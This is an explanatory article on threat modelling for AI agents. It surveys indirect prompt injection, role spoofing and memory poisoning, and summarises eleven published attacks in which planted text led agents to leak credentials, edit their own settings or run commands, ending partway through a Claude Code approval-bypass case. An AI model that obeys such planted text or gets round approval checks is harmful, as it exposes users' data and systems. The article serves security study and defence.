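# Threat modelling of AI agent architectures against published attacks

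## How AI agents work and what threat modelling is

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to find ways an attacker could misuse it, and deciding in advance what to do about them. Software companies have had written methods for it since at least 1999. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, together with the software around it. The older methods are hard to apply to agents because agents choose their actions by reading text, some of which strangers can write.

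An AI agent might read an employee's email, search the company's internal documents and send messages. Snyk, a company that sells security software, opens *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) with nearly the same example. The agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model itself has no access to the mailbox. Ordinary programs, called tools, fetch the mail, run the search and send the message. The context is all the text the model reads at one step: the developers' standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, anything recalled from memory, and whatever the tools have returned so far. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open community for software security, separates short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which persists between sessions.

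Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about delivery terms. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents what happens next as a short algorithm. The software assembles the context and passes it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool with specific arguments. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the list of messages, and passes the whole list back to the model. On the first pass the assistant fetches the supplier's email, on the second it searches the documents for delivery terms, and on the third it sends a reply. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a set maximum number of steps.

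The model reads the supplier's email before it decides what to search for and whom to write to, so text an attacker planted in the email can influence those decisions. When a context grows too long, many agents condense it and keep the result. Pirch and colleagues warn that this step may store planted text, which then influences later sessions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software labels each message in this sequence with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and marks the boundaries with reserved symbols that no outsider can enter as text. A model could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine label, which even a very small network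 could do. But a model may not learn this method, because the label, wording and layout nearly always match in ordinary training data. Relying on wording or layout works just as well until someone writes a message whose wording or layout doesn't match its label.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds, whatever its label. Edelman and colleagues found that some models relied more on wording and others on apparent layout, and that imitating both fooled every model they tested. In one of their experiments, text inside a tool result was made to look like a request from the user. The models carried out the attacker's task in more than 95% of attempts, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 72.5%. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so these figures measure how often models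 mistook the source of a request, not their willingness to do harm. On AgentDojo, a public test environment that includes plainly malicious tasks, the models followed planted instructions between 63% and 104% as often as they followed the same instructions from the user, although the experimenters did not filter the planted text in this test.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, web page or tool description. The attacker needs no account on the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The email assistant is more exposed, because anyone who knows the employee's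 address can put text into its context.

That article's title compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database never executes the input. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because they only predict the next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can manipulate into acting on its behalf. A designer should then assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools.

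There is some dispute about how far that pessimism applies. Edelman and colleagues also built a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a tool's text as the user's, and it separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly. That is encouraging for catching impersonation, but the detector may not catch planted text that persuades the model without posing as anyone. Training has also offered only limited protection. When the same researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist imitated wording, imitated layout still worked.

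### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to identify security and privacy concerns. Because the analysis relies on a description of the system, any error in that description carries into the result. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore recommends that teams model the system as it actually operates, including how the software assembles the context, rather than the simplified version in the design documents.

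Most current practice follows four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words as follows:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

To answer "What are we working on?" for the email assistant, the team would list the mailbox, the document index, the model and the sending tool, and record who can write to each. One thing that can go wrong is that an outsider's email leads the assistant to send out an internal document. The team might respond by removing the sending tool, requiring the employee's approval for each message, or accepting the risk and recording why. To check whether it did a good job, the team could test whether such an email still succeeds.

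Shostack, who refined the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014, objects to the common practice of changing the first to "What are we building?" Shostack thinks this leads a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are hard to change, instead of focusing on what it is changing now. The third question allows a team to redesign a feature, transfer a risk or accept it, as well as make repairs. The Manifesto softens the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?", and OWASP adopts that version for agents. Shostack grants that this suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from whether the practice improves over the years.

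Agents make two of these questions harder to answer because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A team asking what can go wrong has to consider a range of behaviour. Microsoft points out that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. One successful test of a defence is also weak evidence that the team did a good job.

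### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram shows a system's components, data stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. Tom DeMarco described a widely used notation in 1979 for designing information systems, long before it was applied to security. Shostack's 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* lists the notation's four elements. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, here the employee and the supplier. Processes are running code, such as the agent software and its tools. Data stores hold data at rest, such as the mailbox and the long-term memory, and data flows are the arrows between these elements. Microsoft chose the notation because it is easy to understand and many attacks involve data moving through a system. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

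Microsoft added the trust boundary to this. A trust boundary is a line in the architecture where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Shostack defines it by privilege level, which differs between the two sides. The assistant has one boundary where outside mail enters the mailbox and another where the agent software passes a request to the sending tool.

Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries both fit agents imperfectly. The diagrams have no loops or decision rules, so the analyst has to trace the agent's loop by hand and check what each pass has added to the context. A boundary drawn at the mailbox does not extend inside the model, where the supplier's email sits next to the employee's request. Pirch and colleagues derived a general architecture for such systems and examined four widely used agents. They found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted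 data in one shared context.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in *The threats to our products* (1999), an article in an internal Microsoft journal. The article did not become public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

Several papers have since applied the list to AI. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies it to the identity and accountability of autonomous agents. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

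| Category | What it means | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as a valid user or resource | An outsider opens a session with ServiceNow's assistant under another person's email address (Snyk) |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An altered model runs in place of the approved one (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*) |
| Repudiation | Acting in a way that nobody can trace or prove | An owner disclaims what the agent did (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*) |
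| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not see it | Text from one user's conversation leaks into another's (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*) |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable for a time | Somebody creates agents in such numbers that they exhaust storage and bandwidth (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*) |
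| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one should have | An agent spends beyond its budget or acts after its authority has expired (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*) |

Prompt injection can fit several STRIDE categories. The MCP paper classifies it as tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation for generative models, treats getting past a model's safeguards as elevation of privilege. The experiments in which a tool's text passed for the user's look most like spoofing, and if a document leaks as a result, information disclosure applies too. The disagreement does little harm as long as the team uses the categories to search for threats and does not expect each attack to fit only one. Kohnfelder and Garg already observed that in sophisticated attacks one minor break-in leads to another.

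It helps to tie the categories to places in the design. Microsoft's later method, "STRIDE per element", lists the threats to look for at each type of element in the diagram. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) does something similar for the boundaries inside an agent's software. The threat to look for is elevation of privilege where a file path reaches the host computer, and information disclosure where a web address or log message goes out.

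### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it into steps joined by AND and OR. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) made the technique widely known, though *Attack Tree Origins*, by the attack tree software vendor Amenaza, traces it to earlier research sponsored by the US National Security Agency. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock OR cut the safe open OR learn the combination, among other ways. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires listening to a conversation AND getting the owner to say the combination during it.

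For the assistant, the goal at the top of the tree might be that an internal document reaches an outsider. Four steps joined by AND sit below it: the attacker's text enters the context, the model follows it, the agent retrieves the document, and some channel carries the document out. The first step has its own OR branches, since the text could arrive in an email or in a shared file that the search turns up. A defender who reliably blocks any one of the four steps stops the attack, but blocking only the email branch isn't enough because the text could still arrive in a shared file. Schneier also assigned values such as cost to the steps to compare attacks.

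### Published attacks as a yardstick

All of these techniques depend on somebody thinking of what can go wrong, and some people are better at this than others. Shostack reports that at Microsoft, even experts' brainstorming had problems with completeness and repeatability. He also reports that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, just as security experts might not know how to think like a professional chef. As part of Microsoft's response, his colleagues Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard analysed reported vulnerabilities, and that work led to STRIDE per element.

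A published attack has worked against a real system, even if only in a researcher's demonstration, and its steps are documented for others to follow. One example is ForcedLeak, which the company Noma Security found in Salesforce's agent product. According to Snyk, a public web form passed an outsider's text into a customer database. When a salesperson asked for a summary, an internal agent read that text, used its own valid permissions to query the database for other records, and presented the results in a way the attacker could retrieve. A team with a different product can ask whether any public form feeds a field that its agent reads, and whether an agent that summarises one record needs permission to search them all.

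Known attacks also expose weaknesses in the analysis itself. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a consultant's guide, describes a hypothetical STRIDE review that checks a company assistant one component at a time. Mailbox access is authenticated, the retrieval system filters its inputs, the model sits behind access controls and the tools have permission checks, so every component passes. Schneider then treats EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot, as a chain in which the system works as designed at each step. Incoming text influences what the system retrieves, which changes the plan, which triggers a tool, which lets data out. Schneider objects to checking components in isolation, since STRIDE does reveal the problem when applied along the whole path. A team that already knows the chain is much less likely to check only the individual components.

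Threat modellers have plenty of published material to work from. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025, had more than 100 entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities within about half a year, according to Pirch and colleagues. Of these, 5 were critical and 41 were high severity. Published records over-represent products that researchers can easily inspect, and a design that withstands every attack in them may still fall to an unpublished one. But if a design fails against a known attack, outsiders can already read about its weakness.

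## Describing an agent's architecture so that it can be checked

A team checking whether a published attack would work against its agent needs a description detailed enough to trace the attack through the system. "The assistant has access to email" is too vague because it leaves out who can put text into the mailbox, whether the assistant can send as well as read, and what would stop it from sending. A usable description covers seven things, shown here for the email assistant.

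| What to record | Example entries for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Components | Agent software, model, mailbox tool, search tool, sending tool |
| Data flows | Supplier's email to mailbox, mailbox tool, context and model, then on to the arguments of the sending tool |
| Stores that persist between sessions | Mailbox, document index and long-term memory, with everyone who can write to each |
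| Credentials | The search tool's account, and which documents that account can open |
| Entry points | Incoming mail, shared documents, tool descriptions, the employee's requests |
| Egress (any channel by which data can leave) | Sent mail, web requests, logs that go to an outside monitoring service |
| Where each rule applies | "Write only to known contacts": in the system prompt, in the sending tool's code, or in both |

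Components, flows and stores can be read directly from a data flow diagram. The notation has no symbols for credentials, egress or rules, so these usually need notes beside the diagram.

Credentials are easy to overlook when attention is on the model. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) traces many security failures to the surrounding software, including over-privileged MCP configurations and credentials left exposed in deployment files. OWASP adds that agents often act under their own machine accounts and API keys, which may lack the oversight of a person's login session. If the assistant's search tool uses a service account that can open every document, instead of the employee's permissions, a planted email could make it retrieve files that the employee has no right to read.

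Egress deserves its own entry because data can leave through tools that aren't meant for sending it. A tool for reading web pages can leak data in the addresses it requests, since the model chooses each address and the request sends it to an outside server. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through prompt injection, lists the outbound network channel as a separate component, alongside the model, the code that assembles the context and the tool interface.

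The entry for a rule should name the code that applies it and whatever that code relies on. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence that checks tool calls at run time, identifies the parts of its own design that must work correctly. These include the component that judges each call, the mechanism that intercepts calls, the records of what a person approved, the channel that delivers approvals, and the access controls on the policy. If the email assistant needs approval for each message, its description should say how the approval reaches the sending tool and whether any other tool can send mail without approval.

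*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* describes each boundary with a yes/no question. One is whether text entering the prompt or the memory is safe to place among trusted instructions. Another is whether an argument is safe to pass to a program that executes it. A third is whether an action stays inside its permitted folder, sandbox and size limit. A reviewer can then look for the code that makes each check, which may not exist.

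A description must also state its assumptions and the version of the system it covers. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) does both for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol uses signed authorisations, which protect an order after signing but not the catalogue entries, tool results and agent messages that shaped it. The paper sets aside three assumptions, including that the screen where the user approves a purchase does not run on a language model, and tests eight security requirements.

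They also found that one protocol allowed several architectures. They counted a deployment as a new class if it added a trust boundary between roles, a shared store, a place where tools run, or a path by which a compromise could reach different roles. This gave five classes and 48 threats, eight of which scored high in at least one class. A team can use the same rule to decide when its old description no longer applies. For example, if the email assistant's memory went from being private to each employee to being shared across a department, that would be a new shared store and the team should redo the analysis.

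### Four published templates

OWASP's reference architecture is the closest to what a developer would deploy. It consists of an application with agent functions, one or more models, the services the agent calls, and supporting stores for long-term memory and retrieved documents. The multi-agent version adds messages between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same threats to multi-agent systems. The reference architecture does not list planning and reasoning as components, because in most deployments they are capabilities of the agent software. It also omits credentials and egress from the list, though OWASP discusses agent identities at length among the threats.

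In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) describes MAESTRO, which divides the system by technology into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other applications. The analyst sorts the system's components into these layers, checks each layer against a list of threats, and then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants data in the agent's store, which corrupts the model at its next update. The analyst then ranks the threats, plans countermeasures and keeps monitoring.

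MAESTRO helps a team remember parts it might leave out, such as monitoring dashboards that expose sensitive data. It is less suited to following one piece of text through an agent. For example, Christian Schneider, the consultant whose guide traces EchoLeak as a chain, maps an attack by a malicious MCP server onto MAESTRO's layers. He puts installing the server under the agent ecosystem, the hidden instructions in its tool description under agent frameworks, and the theft of credentials under deployment. The layers alone don't show that these are consecutive steps.

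Schneider's own template has five zones, which follow the path of text through the agent. Input surfaces are all the channels into the context, including emails, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. Planning and reasoning is where the agent chooses its next steps, and tool execution is where those steps take effect. Memory and state covers everything from the current conversation to long-term storage, and inter-agent communication covers messages between agents. The zones don't separately cover model training, deployment or monitoring, so Schneider goes through MAESTRO's layers at the end to check coverage.

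*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting the attack and the harm it does, as well as by architectural layer. Its Layered Attack Surface Model has seven layers: the foundation model, planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside packages and servers, and governance. The survey divides timing into four classes. The harm can come within a single model call, later in the same session, or in a future session. The fourth class covers attacks that aren't tied to sessions, such as a backdoor in the model's weights or a slow drift in behaviour.

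The time axis is most useful for stores. In one of Chu's illustrations, an attachment to a customer's support ticket contains an instruction that the agent saves to long-term memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves that entry and approves a fraudulent refund. Both sessions' logs look routine, so a team that diagrammed the sessions separately could easily miss the connection.

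Placed in the four templates, parts of the email assistant end up as follows.

| Part of the assistant | OWASP component | MAESTRO layer | Schneider's zone | Chu's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Data source | Data operations | Input surfaces | Tool execution |
| Long-term memory | Supporting service | Data operations | Memory and state | Memory |
| Sending tool | Service | Agent ecosystem | Tool execution | Tool execution |
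| Search tool's account | No entry | Deployment and infrastructure | Tool execution | Tool execution |
| Monitoring logs | No entry | Evaluation and observability | No zone | Governance |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, Huang lists tool misuse under the agent ecosystem, although developers usually build tools with a framework from another layer. None of the templates has a place to record which code applies which rule, so a team has to add one.

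Chu also plotted 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 on the grid. Seven of the 28 cells had no defence in any of the papers. Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven. Two of these cover attacks through tools and attacks between agents, both in the class without a link to sessions, and the third covers attacks through the ecosystem that span sessions. The count of three looks too low, because Chu assigns two studies of model backdoors, BackdoorLLM and NeuroStrike, to another of the seven cells, and the paper's table shows at least one paper in six of the seven. Chu alone assigned the papers to cells, and the search largely excluded vendor advisories and conference talks. A cell without a defence therefore means only that the surveyed papers contain none, and a product may still have one.

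Chu draws a stronger conclusion from a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the control reads only its own layer's data and that the planted content appears only in the other layer. Many attacks don't meet the second assumption. For example, text that ends up in memory may first have passed through a tool result, where a filter could have caught it.

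There is some evidence that no single framework is enough. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, giving at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but it gave direct and specific countermeasures for only 14.5%. These scores measure advice about threats, not how well a template describes a system. Still, a sensible approach is to draw the system with OWASP's components or Schneider's zones, use MAESTRO to look for missing parts, and apply Chu's time axis to every store.

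### An architecture derived from real agents

Pirch and colleagues surveyed existing OpenClaw-style agents, which run on the user's own machine and gain new abilities through third-party extensions, and combined their common parts into one architecture. The runtime core at its centre waits for events, schedules work and can protect credentials. An agent core handles each turn, calling the model and the tools. A gateway receives messages and controls who may talk to the agent. The remaining parts are the model, the tools and skills, and two kinds of stored state.

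Their execution algorithm includes the familiar loop of model and tool calls, but the steps before and after the loop matter just as much for a description. When an event *e* arrives, the software builds two messages:

- system prompt = *f*(*I*, *Mₑ*, *T*, *S*, *Cₑ*)
- user prompt = *e*

Here *I* is the agent's identity, a set of text files with its name, style and preferences. *Mₑ* is the long-term memory relevant to the event, *T* the set of tools, *S* the descriptions of installed skills, and *Cₑ* the context of the session. The function *f* merges them into a single text. Memory and third-party skill descriptions, which outsiders may have influenced, therefore enter the system prompt, the message that normally carries the developers' instructions. A timer or a message from another program can also start a run, so the event in the user's place does not always come from a user.

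After the loop, the software returns the parts of the message list that it is set to display. What the recipient sees depends on the gateway, the channel and the configured level of detail. Intermediate messages can contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show, so the reply channel belongs under egress.

Pirch and colleagues separate persistent state, such as identity files, credentials and permissions, from ephemeral state, such as session history, tool outputs and logs. The software can delete ephemeral state at the end of a run, but a memory update may first copy some of it into persistent state. An architecture description needs to show this copying as an arrow from ephemeral to persistent state.

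They then match the parts of an agent to those of an operating system:

| Part of the agent | Part of the operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | Mediates access to the system |
| Tools | System calls | Interface to functions |
| Skills | Programs | Executable units |
| Context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk storage | Persistent storage |
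| Gateway | Network | Communication |
| Timers and regular wake-ups | Scheduler | Plans when work runs |

In the comparison between an agent and an operating system, the most useful parallel is between the model and the user. An operating system has to stay secure even if someone tricks its user into running malicious software. Likewise, an agent's protections should hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. A reviewer can also use the comparison to look for three boundaries: between the outside network and the agent, between the core software and the resources the model can use directly, and between the agent and the host's files.

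The analogy is weaker where agents lack the separation that operating systems enforce. On many computers, nearly every attempt to read a file goes through one system call, so the system can check it in one place. An agent may have several tools that read files, and a malicious skill can replace the program behind a trusted tool's name. In many agents, the model interface, tool execution, memory and file access also share one level of trust, so a boundary shown on the drawing may not be enforced. Skills also correspond only loosely to programs, because a skill usually just describes how to reach a goal and the model decides which tools to call.

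The gateway handles incoming messages and the agent's replies, but browsing tools, shell commands and skills can open their own connections. A team that listed the gateway as the only exit would miss those connections.

Pirch and colleagues left out coding assistants and hosted agents, which usually have more tightly controlled tools and privileges. For their tests, they also assumed that the initial pairing of a user's account with the agent was secure. A company that runs a hosted assistant can reuse most of the parts, but it should add the pairing step back in.

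### An experiment on data flow diagrams

Diagramming an architecture takes work, and there is little direct evidence on whether diagrams help people analyse its security. Simon Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first experiment on the question, reported in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. Twenty-four master's students on a software security course in Hamburg, with an average of 1.1 years of work experience, analysed two similar open-source applications made of microservices, small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network.

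The study used a within-groups design, so every student worked both with and without a diagram. One group analysed the first application without a diagram and, a week later, the second with one. The other group did the reverse. Everyone had the source code and a short written description. The diagrams were annotated with security features such as encryption and had traceability links from each item to the lines of code that prove it exists.

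The students answered six questions. Two asked for the port number of the service that receives outside requests and the library behind it. The others asked which services a given service connects to, whether those connections are encrypted, whether all the main services check that requests are authorised, and which service handles authorisation. With the diagram, the average score rose from 4.79 to 6.75 out of 9, a statistically significant improvement of 41% (p = 0.0025). The average time was 34 minutes without the diagram and 35 with it.

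Most of the gain came from questions that required knowledge of the programming framework to answer without the diagram. Scores doubled on the question about connections, the only one with a significant improvement on its own. The diagram made little difference to scores on the question of which service handled authorisation, probably because the service's name revealed the answer.

The students also had to point to code that supported their answers, and the diagram alone did not help them do this. Evidence scores were slightly lower with the diagram, 2.71 against 3.08 out of 9, a difference well within chance. Students who reported using the traceability links in more than half of the tasks scored 315% higher on evidence than those who used them less. But the students chose whether to use the links, so part of this gap may be because more careful students used them more.

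Simon Schneider and colleagues name three open challenges. Some students found the diagrams or their annotations hard to understand, and some found the links to the code awkward to follow. The third, which the researchers consider the hardest, is showing that something is missing. If a connection has no encryption label, the reader can't tell whether the connection is unencrypted or nobody checked.

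The results apply only partly to agents. A reviewer of an agent also needs to know which tool connects to which service and under what account, and these facts are in code and configuration, much as they were in the experiment. Missing controls are central to agent reviews, so it would help to write "no check here" and name the person who looked. But the students in the experiment did not have to find attacks or trace how a sentence in an email might change a later action. They also received finished diagrams, so the experiment did not measure how much effort it takes to draw one or how much harm a wrong one does.

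Experienced analysts might benefit less than students. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a plan to test whether diagrams help practitioners judge if a suspected threat is real. Researchers disagree about how much a diagram should contain. According to Simon Schneider and colleagues, Sion and colleagues argue that the basic notation is insufficient for threat modelling, while Faily and colleagues worry that extra symbols would make diagrams harder to read. The Hamburg results support adding annotations, at least for beginners.

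### What a diagram misses

The model picks its tools at run time, so, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. A drawing of the expected sequence (read the email, search the documents, reply to the supplier) leaves out every other order. Where all tools share one context, the result of any tool can influence the arguments of any later call. That makes 9 possible flows for 3 tools and 400 for 20, counting flows from a tool to a later call of the same tool. It is safer to draw every flow the software permits and remove an arrow only where code blocks it.

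The set of tools can also change after a team has approved the design. OpenClaw-style agents can install skills that come with their own tools, and can modify their own code. The operator of an MCP server can change a tool's description or its behaviour. Christian Schneider recommends pinning each definition, which means storing a cryptographic hash of the approved description and checking the current description against it at every call. This catches a changed description, but not a change in what the tool does if its description stays the same. The architecture description should therefore also record the sandbox, credentials and network access that limit the tool however it behaves.

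Drawings become outdated even when nobody attacks them. A traceability link to code that no longer exists shows that the drawing is out of date. Tools that extract the architecture from code can update the drawing, though *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) distinguishes between maps made from code alone and maps that also use information from the running system. This difference matters more than usual for agents, because someone can change the system prompt or connect a new server without changing the code.

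Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", an inventory that includes the model version, a hash of the system prompt taken at loading, and each tool's version and permissions. The proposal is not yet a standard. A team could compare the running agent's inventory with the approved one, but it would have to trust the provider about the version of a closed model, because customers cannot inspect the weights. Long-term memory doesn't suit this comparison because it is supposed to change. For memory, the description can only specify who may write to it and require a recorded source for each entry.

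## The difference between stated rules and enforced rules

Suppose the email assistant's designers decide that it may write only to known contacts. They can put this in the system prompt as a stated rule, which the model reads together with the supplier's email and the rest of the context, and may or may not follow. Or they can make it an enforced rule by having the sending tool compare every recipient with the contact list and block messages to anyone who isn't on it. This check runs after the model calls the tool, and its result doesn't depend on what led the model to make the call.

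Configuration files can hide this difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md and permission rules from a settings file. Developers write both, and either could contain a line about network access. The program itself enforces the permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the text in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows, so a line there such as "never contact outside servers" is a request to the model that the program doesn't enforce.

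Training a model to follow a stated rule makes compliance more likely but doesn't enforce it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. Their example is a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. A hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from failures, though a model that resists one wording may also resist many similar ones.

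### The model as an untrusted component

Largely the same group developed this into a general position in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Like Pirch and colleagues, they argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. They assume nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation. The system should block a forbidden action whether the request resulted from an attacker's text, an error or the model's own aims. Only an authorised user, administrator or developer may set the policy, and outside content can't expand what it permits.

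*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article from the security company NCC Group, had already advised designers to treat language models as potential threat actors and to deny them anything an attacker shouldn't have. Taken literally, that advice rules out the email assistant, which reads both strangers' messages and internal documents. The 2026 paper allows such an agent because it also calls for the system to control where information may go after the model has read it.

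In computer security, a reference monitor is the code that permits or rejects each action according to the policy. In the email assistant, this is the recipient check in the sending tool. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the check to hold, which here includes the check itself, the contact list and the underlying operating system. The model, most tools and their outputs stay outside the TCB. But if the rule about contacts exists only in the system prompt, the model becomes part of the TCB because nothing else enforces the rule. Christodorescu and colleagues describe many existing agents this way.

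The model can also attack the TCB. If it supplies an oddly formatted address that the recipient check misreads or crashes on, a message may reach someone the check should have blocked. The check must therefore handle any input safely, as an operating system's kernel must handle any input from a hostile program.

The paper then sets out five principles that were established in computer security long before AI agents existed. The examples here apply them to the email assistant.

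| Principle | What it requires | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | To answer a question about delivery terms, the search tool can open the supplier's contract but not the payroll files |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes through the reference monitor | The recipient check also covers calendar invitations, which can carry text to outsiders too |
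| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the TCB | The assistant has no permission to add names to the contact list |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach untrusted places, even indirectly | Text from an internal document can't end up in a message to an outsider |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | Approval prompts show the recipient and the attachment, and are rare enough that the employee reads them |

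Secure information flow differs from the others because it concerns sequences of actions. The assistant may have good reason to open an internal document and to write to a supplier, so a monitor that checks each request separately would allow both, even though together they can leak the document's contents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues on similar grounds that security is a property of an agent's behaviour over time, and that verifiable rules about whole sequences of actions should replace checks on single actions.

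### Eleven published attacks

To support their position, the researchers reviewed eleven published attacks on real products and marked which principles each one violated. They marked secure information flow as violated in all eleven, so the last column below lists only the other principles.

| Attack | What happened | Also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (a different flaw from EchoLeak) | A message led the agent to search private data and put the results in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
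| Devin, exposed ports | A web page led the coding agent to publish its own files through a testing tool | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Outside content wrote instructions into long-term memory | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Planted text led the coding agent to change its own settings file | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script running in the user's browser and taking a login token | Complete mediation |
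| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page steered the agent to a site where the user was logged in, and personal data went to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | Planted text led the agent to send out credentials through its shell or browser | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket led the code editor to leak credentials after the developer had switched off approvals | Least privilege |
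| Claude Code | Text in a code file led the agent to send out secrets through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run a command in the terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The marks add up to eleven cases for secure information flow, six for least privilege, three for complete mediation, and two each for tamper resistance and the human weak link. The written descriptions differ from the marks in three cases. For ChatGPT's memory, the text also lists least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't call for it. For Cursor, the text adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, and for Operator, it leaves out the human weak link. Counting from the text would give seven cases for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for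 the human weak link, with secure information flow still at eleven.

The result for information flow is less striking than it looks. The researchers call the attacks representative but don't explain how they chose them, and ten of the eleven come from one blog, Embrace The Red, so the table can't show how common each failure is among agents in general. The blog's author, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, also co-wrote the 2025 report and has often written about how agents can leak data. The category is also broad. The stated reason for marking Devin's exposed ports is that the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin, which would be true of any indirect prompt injection.

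Even so, a designer can in principle block the effects of all eleven attacks with code at the point of action, which doesn't need to recognise the planted text. In nine cases data left the system or could have done, and in the other two, Amp and AI ClickFix, the attacker's commands ran on the user's machine. The claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks is retrospective, though, since the paper reports no experiment with a repaired product. The researchers also admit that some of their suggested defences would be incomplete, because, for example, nobody can list every safe web address for Copilot in advance.

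### Claude Code's approval requirement

Two of the cases show in more detail how a stated rule can differ from the enforced one. In spring 2025, Claude Code asked the developer for permission before running shell commands. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger noticed during ordinary use that a few commands ran without a prompt, and found a list in the program's code that exempted them. Rehberger then asked Claude to look for weaknesses in the list. Claude identified four exempt commands, all for diagnosing network problems, that could send data to an outside server.

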